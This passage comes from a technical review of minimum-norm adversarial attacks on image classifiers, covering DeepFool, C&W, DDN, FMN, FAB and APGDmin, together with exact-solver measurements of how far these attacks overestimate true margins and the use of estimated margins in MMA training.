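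The ideal initial radius is the true margin. A ball of that size touches the boundary only at the nearest boundary point (or points, if several tie), so the logit margin is zero there and positive everywhere else in the ball. If PGD found the lowest logit margin in that ball, it would have found the nearest boundary point. AN-PGD therefore works best when it starts with a good guess of the margin. MMA training uses the perturbation length it found for the same example on the previous pass through the data as its guess.

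### DeepFool

DeepFool has no radius. At the current point xᵢ it computes, for every rival class k, the score gap gₖ = f_k(xᵢ) − f_y(xᵢ) and its gradient wₖ. It selects the class l with the smallest |gₖ|/‖wₖ‖₂, whose linearised boundary is closest, and projects onto that boundary:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (|g_l| / ‖w_l‖₂²) · w_l.

For the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest |gₖ|/‖wₖ‖₁ and takes the step (|g_l| / ‖w_l‖₁) · sign(w_l). It stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, since the steps can converge to a point exactly on the boundary. With two classes, the algorithm is a form of Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. It usually needed fewer than three steps, and on a small CIFAR-10 network it took 0.22 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, compared with more than 7 seconds for the earlier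 optimisation method.

Each projection is the shortest path from the current point to the linearised boundary, but several projections in a row need not add up to the shortest path from the input x. The update has no term that pulls the point back towards x.

In the example, the first projection lands on (0.8, 0.4), which the network already misclassifies, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance of 0.912, 15% above the true margin. The line to this point crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.832, so overshoot contributes a factor of 1.10 and direction a factor of 1.05. Most of the overshoot arises because the linear approximation puts the boundary too far away, and the fixed multiplier of 1.02 explains only a small part.

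DeepFool needs a gradient for every class. The implementation described in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lets the user limit how many classes it tests. This saves computation, but the nearest boundary may belong to an untested class.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack, or C&W, comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It replaces the requirement that the network misclassify the point with a penalty. Its ℓ2 version minimises

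‖δ‖₂² + C · max(m(x + δ), 0)

by gradient descent, with a change of variables that keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. An outer binary search adjusts the weight C, and the attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation. The attack also has an ℓ∞ version, but as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes, the ℓ∞ norm is hard to optimise because it penalises only the largest change.

The weight needed depends on the input. At the nearest boundary point, the squared distance pulls the search back towards x with strength 2d, where d is the true margin, and the penalty pushes the other way with strength C‖∇m‖. The search can settle on the boundary only if C is at least

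2d / ‖∇m‖.

In the example this threshold is 0.538. With C = 0.5 the sum has its minimum at (0.5, 0.5), which the network still classifies correctly. With C = 0.6 the minimum is the nearest boundary point. A larger C would keep the minimum there, but gradient descent takes steps of finite size, and when C is large a step can move the point well past the boundary.

Multiplying all the network's scores by ten divides the threshold by ten, so no single weight suits every network. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best weight for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger weights, which is what the formula predicts if their margins are longer and their scores change more slowly.

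With the usual settings, C&W tries nine weights on the misclassification loss, for up to 10,000 steps each. A search this long overshoots the boundary only slightly, and its remaining error comes mainly from local minima. With few steps, C&W uses some of them on weights too small to cross the boundary and others on weights that overshoot it.

### DDN and FMN

Rony and colleagues proposed DDN, for Decoupled Direction and Norm, to avoid the search over weights. DDN changes the radius at every step instead:

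- if the network misclassifies the current point, ε_k = (1 − γ)ε_{k−1};
- if it does not, ε_k = (1 + γ)ε_{k−1}.

The attack then takes a step of length α along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and rescales the whole perturbation to length ε_k. The radius usually starts at 1, with γ = 0.05. A hundred consecutive 5% reductions shrink it to about 0.006, small enough to find an image that changes class when one colour value moves by 1/255.

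Once DDN's search direction has stabilized, its radius alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One reduction and one increase together multiply the radius by 1 − γ², or 0.9975 with γ = 0.05, so the radius at which the attack succeeds falls by 0.25% every two steps.

FMN, for Fast Minimum-Norm, extends this idea to other norms. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, set the radius with three rules, where δ\* is the smallest successful perturbation so far and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm:

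- before any success, ε_k = ‖δ_{k−1}‖_p + m/‖∇m‖_q, the first-order estimate of where the boundary lies;
- after a success, if the network classifies the current point correctly, ε_k = (1 + γ_k)ε_{k−1};
- if the network misclassifies the current point, ε_k is the smaller of (1 − γ_k)ε_{k−1} and ‖δ\*‖_p.

FMN then updates the perturbation,

δ_k = Π( δ_{k−1} − α_k ∇m/‖∇m‖₂ ),

where Π projects onto the ball of radius ε_k, and clips the result to valid colour values. Both γ_k and α_k shrink over the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary. Unlike DDN, FMN leaves a perturbation alone if it is already shorter than the radius. It also follows the logit margin rather than the cross-entropy, and it does not need an initial radius. The output is δ\*.

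With α = 1 and γ = 0.05, FMN succeeds in the example at radii of 0.894, 0.850 and 0.807. It fails at 0.767, which is below the true margin, and then succeeds at 0.805. After five steps the estimate is 1.4% too high. The direction improves because FMN computes new gradients close to the boundary.

DDN and FMN still end at a locally nearest boundary point, though a closer one may exist elsewhere. FMN's result also depends on its first few gradients. Pintor and colleagues found that FMN did slightly worse than competing attacks on some robust networks, and suggested that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images had hindered its first steps. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, starts the search with no limit on the radius so that it can explore before the constraint tightens.

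### FAB

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack of Croce and Hein, linearises the boundary and selects the closest class as DeepFool does. It then computes two projections onto the same linearised boundary, one from the current point xᵢ and one from the original input x. Let δᵢ and δₓ be the steps from these two points to their projections. The update is

xᵢ₊₁ = clip[ (1 − a)(xᵢ + ηδᵢ) + a(x + ηδₓ) ],

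a = min( ‖δᵢ‖ / (‖δᵢ‖ + ‖δₓ‖), a_max ).

The second term pulls the search towards the boundary point that would be closest to x if the linear approximation were exact. The pull is weak when xᵢ is close to the boundary, because the approximation is reliable near xᵢ but less so near x. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use a_max = 0.1 and η = 1.05. Setting η above 1 carries each step slightly past the linearised boundary.

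Whenever the network misclassifies the new point, FAB records its distance and moves the point 10% of the way back to x, so the next step starts closer to x but still near the boundary. At the end, FAB runs three rounds of interpolation between x and the closest misclassified point it found, which removes most of the remaining overshoot.

In the example, FAB's first step goes in the same direction as DeepFool's and reaches a distance of 0.939. After the move back, the projection of the input onto the new linearised boundary is only 6 degrees off the direction of the nearest boundary point. The current point stays close to the boundary, so the pull towards this projection is weak and FAB turns gradually. Its best distance after ten steps is 0.808, and the final interpolation reduces this to 0.800, less than 1% above the true margin.

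DeepFool projects a point onto the linearised boundary and then clips it to valid pixel values, which may move it off that boundary. FAB restricts the projection itself to valid values. Croce and Hein added FAB's components to DeepFool in stages and tested each version on an adversarially trained MNIST network. Each addition made the attack stronger.

FAB has no step size, and multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change its output. The same scaling can change the output of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. If the scores are very large, the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not help an attack find misclassified points even though such points are nearby.

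Croce and Hein found an extreme case in a CIFAR-10 network trained with a special loss but without adversarial training. At a radius of 8/255, PGD left its accuracy at 90.2%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3%. Dividing the network's scores by a million, which changes no prediction, let PGD reduce the accuracy to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. AN-PGD would also fail on such a network, because it takes its direction from PGD and its bisection cannot correct a useless direction.

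### APGDmin

Scionis and colleagues introduced APGDmin in 2026. It modifies APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD with an adaptive step size, to search for the smallest adversarial perturbation instead of searching within a fixed radius. Each example has its own radius, which starts at a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. When the attack succeeds, the radius shrinks towards the length of the smallest successful perturbation so far. When it fails, the radius grows. These changes get smaller over the run, as in FMN.

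When the radius changes, APGDmin scales the step size by the same factor so that steps do not become too coarse as the ball shrinks. At set checkpoints, it can also halve the step size and return to the best misclassified point. Returning to this point helps refine the estimate on the current part of the boundary, but it does not help the attack find a closer part.

### Cost per step

At each step, PGD, C&W, DDN and FMN need about one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute a gradient. AN-PGD adds a few forward passes for its bisection. FAB uses two forward passes and one backward pass, but the backward pass must compute a gradient for every class. For CIFAR-10, these gradients contain 10 × 3,072 numbers per image. For a thousand classes and colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, they contain about 150 million.

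Croce and Hein offer a targeted version of FAB, which projects only onto the boundary with one chosen class. It computes the gradient of only one score difference, so its running time does not grow with the number of classes.

Pintor and colleagues measured the speed of the attacks in ℓ2 on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. They counted each forward pass as one query and allowed about 1,000 queries per run. The third column gives the number of queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final distance.

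| Attack | Milliseconds per query | Queries to within 10% | Median distance, tuned per image | Median distance, one setting for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 84.3 | 18 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| C&W | 25.9 | 67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| DDN | 24.1 | 13 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| FMN | 24.9 | 28 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Tuning per image meant running each attack 10 to 16 times on every image and keeping the best result. With a single setting for all images, C&W's median distance rose by 28% and DDN's by only 3%. C&W's figures in published comparisons therefore depend heavily on how much the researchers tuned the attack.

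### Why training uses short attacks

An ordinary training update needs one forward and one backward pass. Each attack step adds another pair, so training with 10 steps of PGD takes about 11 times as much computation, and training with 100 steps of DDN takes about 101 times as much. The attack also has to run again on every pass through the data, because the weights have changed. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) also notes that iterative attacks keep finding smaller perturbations if they have more time, but adversarial training needs fast attacks.

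In Rony and colleagues' tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, the full C&W attack took 1,793 seconds for 1,000 images, while 100 steps of DDN took 4.7 seconds. At those speeds, one pass over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about 25 hours with C&W and 4 minutes with DDN. DDN also found slightly closer adversarial examples, at an average distance of 0.150 compared with 0.154 for C&W. Running DDN for 1,000 steps reduced its average only to 0.148.

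On MNIST, the full C&W attack found the smallest perturbations, with an average distance of 1.40, but it computed about 54,000 gradients per batch. When it was limited to 100 gradients, split over four weights, its average rose to 1.74, while DDN reached 1.46 with the same limit. So an attack that gives the best estimates in a final evaluation can be a poor choice inside a training loop.

Even 100 attack steps per image require a lot of computation during training. When Rony and colleagues trained a larger CIFAR-10 network with DDN, they first trained it on unperturbed images for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and then used the attack only for a final 30. If each attack step counts as one ordinary training pass, those 30 epochs took as much computation as about 3,000 ordinary ones.

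### Restarts, targeted runs and pools

Restarts and targeted runs use extra computation to look for closer parts of the boundary. FAB begins each restart at a random point whose distance from x is half the best distance so far. Croce and Hein compared 10 starts with 100 on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five radii per norm. With 100 starts, average robust accuracy was less than one percentage point lower in the two most common norms (45.5% instead of 46.2% in ℓ∞, and 35.6% instead of 36.4% in ℓ2), but nearly four points lower in ℓ1 (29.5% instead of 33.3%).

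*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* says that an untargeted attack needs less computation than attacking every class in turn and keeping the closest result, but is often less accurate. Croce and Hein report that targeted FAB, aimed at the highest-scoring rival classes, almost always gave lower robust accuracy than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but ordinary FAB was almost always better on MNIST.

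Scionis and colleagues used an algorithm to allocate a fixed number of forward and backward passes per image. Starting with no runs, it repeatedly added whichever run improved the pooled estimate most per pass. With 12,000 passes in ℓ∞, it allocated 8,700 to restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. In ℓ2, it allocated 4,000 to restarts and 4,700 to targeted runs. With 4,000 passes, it added no targeted runs in either norm, which suggests that they are worth running only after the options that improve the estimate more per pass have run out.

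Combining attacks can also give a smaller distance estimate than any single attack, because different attacks do best on different images. Rony and colleagues ran C&W, DeepFool and DDN on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network and kept the smallest perturbation for each image. The average was 1.69, compared with 1.84 for DDN alone, 2.08 for C&W and 4.96 for DeepFool. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the reduction was smaller, from 0.673 to 0.660.

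Combining attacks in a pool helps little if they fail on the same images. Pintor and colleagues warn that most attacks are small variations of one technique and tend to fail together. In ℓ2, Scionis and colleagues' algorithm allocated no passes to DDN or FMN at any budget, though both were in the pool, probably because other attacks already found perturbations at least as small on most images. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it would not faithfully evaluate a network with masked gradients.

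Comparisons between attacks also depend on how the attacks are implemented. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They gave each the same limit on forward and backward passes, because attacks differ in how many passes they use per iteration. They found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results.

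Many implementations also return the last point of the search instead of the closest misclassified one, so Cinà and colleagues recorded the best point themselves. This matters for DDN and FMN, whose points keep crossing the boundary. In the two-coordinate example, the network correctly classifies FMN's fourth point, although the attack had already found a misclassified point at 0.807.

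## How large the overestimate is

On small networks, for which a solver can compute the true margin, the closest point found by any of seven attacks overestimates the margin by 2% to 4% on average. PGD alone overestimates it by 11% to 20%, even with thousands of steps per image, and a line search along a single gradient direction overestimates it by 32% to 44%. Exact solvers cannot handle the much larger networks that researchers normally use for photographs, so the available measurements for those networks only compare attacks with one another.

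### How a solver finds the true margin

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search for the nearest misclassified point into a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their solver, MIPVerify, relies on the fact that a ReLU unit is linear once it is fixed as on or off. Let z be the unit's input, which lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0, and let y = max(0, z) be its output. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on:

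y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y to be 0 if a = 0 and to equal z if a = 1. To find an ℓ∞ margin, the solver minimises the largest change to any input coordinate, subject to these constraints for every unit and the condition that the network misclassifies the changed input.

The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves a linear program whose minimum cannot exceed the true margin, because its constraints are looser. The solver then splits the problem by setting one unit's a to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and keeps splitting any branch that could still contain a closer point. Each misclassified point it finds gives an upper bound on the margin. When the best upper bound equals the lowest lower bound among the remaining branches, the solver has proved that no closer point exists.

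The one-unit ReLU example from earlier, g(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 2.5 · max(0, x − 0.4), needs only one split, on a. Gradient descent from x = 0 returned a distance of 2, so the solver only has to search between −2 and 2. When a can be fractional, the lower bound is 0, which rules out no distance. Fixing a = 0 gives a nearest solution of x = −2, and fixing a = 1 gives x = 1, so the margin is 1.

A unit that stays on, or stays off, over the whole search region needs no such variable. Tjeng and colleagues first look for these units with quick, rough bounds, then compute tighter bounds only for the units that the rough ones don't decide. The running time depends more on how many units remain undecided after this than on the total number of units. For example, they checked two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 units, at a radius of 0.1. In the network trained to make robustness easy to prove, an average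 of 121 units per image remained undecided, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. In the network trained with PGD, 546 remained undecided, and the solver took 136 seconds.

### Seven attacks against exact margins

Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify for the largest comparison of this kind and published the results as the UG100 dataset. They drew about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, spread evenly over the classes, and removed those on which the solver crashed, leaving 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images.

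The experiments used three small architectures each for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each architecture was trained in three ways: with standard training, with PGD adversarial training, and with a version of adversarial training that also prunes weights and discourages ReLU units from switching between active and inactive. The resulting 18 networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. Their accuracy was 84% to 96% on MNIST but only 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10.

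Marro and Lombardi then ran seven attacks on every image in ℓ∞ and kept the smallest successful perturbation:

- PGD;
- the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start;
- the fast gradient sign method;
- C&W;
- DeepFool;
- the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified point and follows the boundary towards the input;
- uniform random noise.

Attacks that require a radius were run with up to 50 radii per image. The main MIPVerify run allowed up to two hours per image, and the whole project took about 45,000 core-hours.

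The pool's mean distance was 4.09% above the true mean on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. A set of attack settings that required less computation gave overestimates of 4.65% and 2.04%, respectively. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the pool's distance was within 1/255 (the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel value) of the true margin. But 1/255 is a loose tolerance for networks with such short margins. The fast gradient sign method met it on 69% of the images, although its mean distance was 32% too high.

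The estimates also followed the true margins closely. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line to the two distances and found an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, where 1 means every point lies on the line. They point out that an error this regular is easy to correct. However, R² can be high even when the error is large. On CIFAR-10, random noise gave distances about 13 times the true margins, with an R² of 0.91.

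The pool's errors differ between networks:

| Network (parameters) | Ordinary training | PGD adversarial training | Adversarial training with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A (79,510) | 1.51% | 2.48% | 2.14% |
| MNIST B (2,674) | 3.38% | 4.34% | 4.80% |
| MNIST C (3,098) | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-10 A (18,234) | 1.62% | 4.42% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10 B (11,330) | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.38% |
| CIFAR-10 C (1,922) | 2.11% | 3.10% | 2.35% |

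For all six architectures, the error was larger after PGD adversarial training than after ordinary training, averaging 4.4% compared with 2.4%. Estimated margins may therefore be less accurate for adversarially trained networks, and a comparison based on them would slightly exaggerate how much the training helped.

### A single attack

Training methods that estimate margins usually run one short attack, not a pool. Marro and Lombardi's appendices give the average error of each attack by itself, at both the expensive and the cheaper settings:

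| Attack | MNIST, expensive | MNIST, cheaper | CIFAR-10, expensive | CIFAR-10, cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| C&W | 17.5% | 22.6% | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 21.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 18.5% | 18.7% | 509% | 50.6% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 44.4% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 522% | 1,207% | 1,618% |
| Best of all seven | 4.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

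PGD's error is several times as large as the pool's. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of steps per run from 200 to 5,000, with a smaller step size, reduced PGD's error by less than one percentage point, so a longer PGD search would probably not remove the rest.

No attack is reliably the best. DeepFool had the smallest error of any single attack on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it did worse than PGD at both settings. A weak attack can still be useful in a pool. The Brendel and Bethge attack overestimated the distance by 18.5% on MNIST, but removing it raised the pool's error from 4.1% to 6.8%, presumably because it approaches the boundary from the other side and finds points that the other attacks miss. The fast gradient sign method and random noise added essentially nothing to the pool.

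Even the PGD setting that used less compute took 200 steps at each of up to 50 radii, or as many as 10,000 steps per image, while adversarial training often uses about ten. The fast gradient sign method with a search over radii uses only the gradient at the input, so its error roughly indicates what to expect from an attack with very little compute. On these networks, an attack short enough for training would probably have an average error between those of these two attacks, or 16% to 44% on MNIST and 20% to 32% on CIFAR-10.

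These figures help in judging studies that treat one attack's distances as margins. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, call the exact margin intractable and assume it equals DeepFool's distance. They report that the boundary moves closer to both training and test images during ordinary training, and that adversarial training greatly reduces this trend. An overestimate that changed during training could create a trend by itself, which a constant overestimate of 20% would not. Small differences between epochs or training methods are therefore less trustworthy than large ones.

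### Unsolved images and small networks

Marro and Lombardi excluded every image for which MIPVerify had not proved its answer optimal. This removed an average of 11.95% of MNIST images and 16.30% of CIFAR-10 images, but the share varied widely. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 B network, the solver finished only 56% of the images.

The attack pool's error may be larger on the images that the solver did not finish. Marro and Lombardi used the pool's distance to limit the region that the solver had to search. If that distance was much too long, the region was larger than necessary and more units stayed undecided, so the solver was more likely to run out of time. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 B network, the pool's error was 3.17% for the 59% of images that the solver finished. If the error were 20% for the other 41%, the overall error would be about 10%.

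The solver finished every image on all three CIFAR-10 C networks, and the pool's errors there were 2.11%, 3.10% and 2.35%, similar to those on the other CIFAR-10 networks. The error was again larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Missing images therefore cannot fully explain either result, although the CIFAR-10 C networks are also the smallest of the 18.

The small size of the networks is a more serious limitation. Most had one hidden layer, none had more than two, and the largest had 80,000 parameters. ResNet-18, a common choice in robustness research, has 18 layers and about 11 million parameters. Marro and Lombardi also spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish, and networks that are easy to solve exactly may also be easy to attack. Within the tested range, the error did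 not grow with size, and the largest MNIST network had the smallest errors on that dataset. But these results are weak evidence about networks more than a hundred times larger.

### PGD at a fixed radius

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with an exact method at fixed radii, counting the MNIST test images for which each method could find a misclassified perturbation. The table covers four networks with the same architecture, each trained for the radius shown with a method that minimises a provable bound on the loss. The last column, calculated from their figures, excludes images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

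| Radius | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a radius of 0.4, the network's true robust accuracy was 51%, but PGD estimated it at 61%. For a smaller network trained with PGD and tested at a radius of 0.1, the estimate was closer, at 91.0% compared with a true value of 90.3%, but PGD still missed 12% of the vulnerable images.

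The images PGD missed mostly had true margins close to the radius. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from one random start per image and grouped the images by true margin. PGD nearly always succeeded when the margin was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the margin approached the radius. They suggest that fewer starting points lead PGD to a misclassified point when the nearest one is close to the edge of the ball. They also warn that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that as many margins as possible are just below the radius.

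### Errors on individual images

Carlini and colleagues measured the error of the C&W attack on their 72-unit MNIST networks, using repeated yes-or-no queries to an exact solver to find each minimum distance to within 0.001. In ℓ∞, the solver's distances were on average 11.6% shorter than the attack's, on both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one. In ℓ1, they were 6.3% shorter on the adversarially trained network. These distances are to a chosen wrong label, whereas the margin is the distance to the closest of the nine wrong labels, so the percentages are not exactly errors in the margin.

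The averages cover only the combinations of image and label for which the solver finished. For the others, Carlini and colleagues used the closest point known when time ran out, which may be the one the attack found. Including those cases lowered the average improvement on the ordinary network from 11.6% to 6.0%. An unfinished search can make an attack look more accurate than it is.

The overestimates had little effect on the comparison between the two networks. In the 35 of 90 combinations that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, while the average distance found by C&W rose by a factor of 4.3. But in 7 of the 35, the exact distance was shorter on the adversarially trained network, by an average of 12.8%. That is about the size of the attack's average error, so such differences could not be established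 from the attack's results alone.

Errors on single images can be far above the average. On the adversarially trained network, the exact answers for one image of a 9 were between 21% and 47% better than the attack's. The error was larger for the ship image described earlier, from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary. The attack found a distance of 0.494, but there was a boundary point at 0.178, so the attack's distance was at least about 2.8 times the true margin.

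The attack's limit of 0.5 largely determined that result. For another image in the same study, the closest boundary point that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary could find was 2.14 away, about 12 times as far as for the first image. An attack limited to 0.5 would return a distance near 0.5 for the first image and no distance for the second.

### How far exact solvers reach

Tjeng and colleagues' largest network had 107,496 ReLU units, yet at a radius of 8/255 the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Training had left an average of 1,906 units per image whose on/off state the solver still had to determine. It had also made the network less accurate, with 73% of the images misclassified even without an attack.

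The survey *SoK* (2020) gives similar limits. It reports that exact methods can check networks of up to about 100,000 units within several minutes if the networks were trained to be easy to verify. For other networks, the limit is about 10,000 units and six layers, which corresponds to small CIFAR-10 models. These limits are for checking whether a misclassified point exists within one radius. Finding a margin usually takes more work, because the solver has to minimise the distance or repeat the check at several radii.

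According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), exact methods still struggle with deep networks because their running time can grow exponentially, while faster, approximate methods lose too much precision. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise describes a choice between accepting approximate bounds and using more computation.

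Exact answers also depend on exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes altered versions of an MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues had used to test MIPVerify. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Leading verifiers did not account for all the ways such networks could behave in real computing environments. These networks were built to exploit rounding, so the result is not a reason to expect large errors in UG100, but a distance calculated as exact may not be exact for a network in use.

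### Large networks and the attack frontier

Without exact margins, researchers can still measure how far an attack falls short of the best known result. Cinà and colleagues introduced a score for this in AttackBench, and Scionis and colleagues used it in July 2026 to test combinations of attacks. The reference is the attack frontier, the smallest distance that any attack in a pool finds for each image. The score, called the Attack Optimality Index, compares areas under curves of robust accuracy against radius. Since such an area is an average distance, the index can be written as

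(r − d̄ₐ) / (r − d̄\*),

where d̄ₐ is the attack's average distance over correctly classified images, d̄\* is the frontier's average, and r is the frontier's largest distance for any image. Distances above r count as r. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 100%.

A score one point below 100% can correspond to a distance overestimate of more than 1%. Suppose r is 1 and the frontier's average distance is 0.25. An attack with an average of 0.2575, which is 3% higher, scores (1 − 0.2575)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.7425/0.75, or 99%. The relation between score and error depends on how widely the margins are spread, so an attack with the same score on two networks can have different errors.

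Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks, nearly all built to be robust, on 1,000 images each. Each attack in their pool could take up to 500 steps per run, with five random restarts and nine targeted runs where the attack allowed them. They compared AutoAttack with a combination of attacks from the pool, limited to at most 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. AutoAttack tests one radius at a time, so they ran it at ten radii per network and interpolated between the results.

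| Norm | AutoAttack, lowest to highest score | 12,000-pass combination, lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 98.3% to 99.9% | 99.1% to 99.9% |
| ℓ2 | 93.7% to 100.0% | 98.4% to 100.0% |
| ℓ1 | 93.6% to 99.3% | 98.3% to 99.4% |

The combination has an advantage in this comparison because its attacks belong to the pool that defines the frontier. Still, the closer points it found are real, and they show that AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. On the ImageNet network where AutoAttack had its lowest ℓ2 score, it measured a robust accuracy of 20.3% at a radius of 3, while the combination measured 15.5%. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack sometimes gave the lower figure. On another ImageNet network, it measured 32.2% at a radius of 4/255 and the combination measured 33.1%, although the combination's index was 99.4%.

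An attack can score near 100% and still overestimate the true margin, because the score compares it only with the best known attack. Marro and Lombardi's pool of seven attacks would score 100% on every one of UG100's small networks if measured against the frontier those attacks define. Yet its average distance on the adversarially trained MNIST C network was 8.76% too high. Nobody has measured the corresponding gap for networks as large as those Scionis and colleagues tested.

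## Training that sets each example's perturbation from its estimated margin

Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation radius for every image, although some images lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. Ding and colleagues argued that a small radius limits robustness, a large one reduces accuracy, and no single value is likely to suit a whole dataset. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, instead perturbs each image by its own estimated margin and re-estimates that margin as the network changes. Errors in the estimate therefore matter more than in fixed-radius training, because they affect which point the network trains on and sometimes whether an image gets any adversarial training.

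### The objective

MMA training looks for weights θ that minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β Σ J(x, y).

The first sum runs over the training images that the network classifies correctly, and the second over those it misclassifies. J is an ordinary classification loss, and β sets the balance between the two sums. With a threshold d_max of 3, an image with a margin of 0.5 contributes 2.5, and an image with a margin of 3.4 contributes nothing. All margins below the threshold have equal weight, and increasing a margin beyond it does not lower the loss further. MMA training aims to maximise the average margin, whereas a support vector machine, the classic margin-based classifier, maximises the smallest margin in the dataset.

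Gradient descent on this objective requires knowing how d(x) changes with the weights. This is awkward to compute because d(x) is itself the result of a minimisation, and changing the weights moves the boundary.

### How the margin changes with the weights

Let x̂ be the nearest boundary point. A small weight change Δθ moves it by some Δx̂, but it stays on the boundary, so its logit margin m remains zero. The two effects on m must cancel:

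∇_θ m(x̂) · Δθ + ∇_x m(x̂) · Δx̂ = 0.

In ℓ2, the line from x to x̂ is parallel to the boundary's normal, so only movement along the normal changes the distance. Putting the two facts together gives

change in d(x) = ∇_θ m(x̂) · Δθ / ‖∇_x m(x̂)‖_q,

where the q-norm is the dual of the norm that measures the margin.

The formula holds in the earlier linear example. With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the point (2, 1) has an ℓ2 margin of 2. Raising b by 0.5 raises the score by 0.5 everywhere, and the weight vector has length 5, so the margin should grow by 0.1. The exact new margin is 10.5/5 = 2.1.

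Ding and colleagues proved that the margin's gradient is proportional to the loss gradient at x̂. Their proof requires a unique nearest point and a smooth loss and norm, which excludes ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm. For ReLU networks they proved the weaker result that some change to the weights lowers the loss at x̂, and that lowering it lengthens the margin. Xu and colleagues later derived the formula above, which also covers ℓ∞.

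A small enough ordinary training step at x̂ is sufficient to lengthen the margin. MMA training uses the cross-entropy loss for this step and leaves out the denominator, ‖∇_x m(x̂)‖_q. Xu and colleagues point out that it therefore does not follow the margin's gradient exactly. Where scores change slowly near the boundary, the denominator is small and the image should get more weight than MMA training gives it.

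### Training at the wrong boundary point

The theorem is about the nearest boundary point, but MMA training has only the point its search returned. Call that point x̃. A gradient step of size η that raises m(x̃) changes the weights by η∇_θ m(x̃), so the formula gives a change in the true margin of

η ∇_θ m(x̂) · ∇_θ m(x̃) / ‖∇_x m(x̂)‖_q.

If x̃ = x̂, the product in the numerator is a squared length, so the margin grows. For any other x̃, the product can be negative. When it is, the true margin shrinks, because the weight changes that raise the true class's score at x̃ lower it at x̂.

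Xu and colleagues note that their formula also holds at a locally nearest boundary point if d means the distance to that point. An update there pushes that piece of the boundary away from the example. An update at a boundary point that isn't locally nearest raises the true class's score at that point, but the closest point on the same piece of boundary may move toward the example or away from it. Neither update guarantees a larger true margin.

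The one-unit ReLU example shows how this can go wrong. The logit margin is

g(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 2.5 · max(0, x − 0.4),

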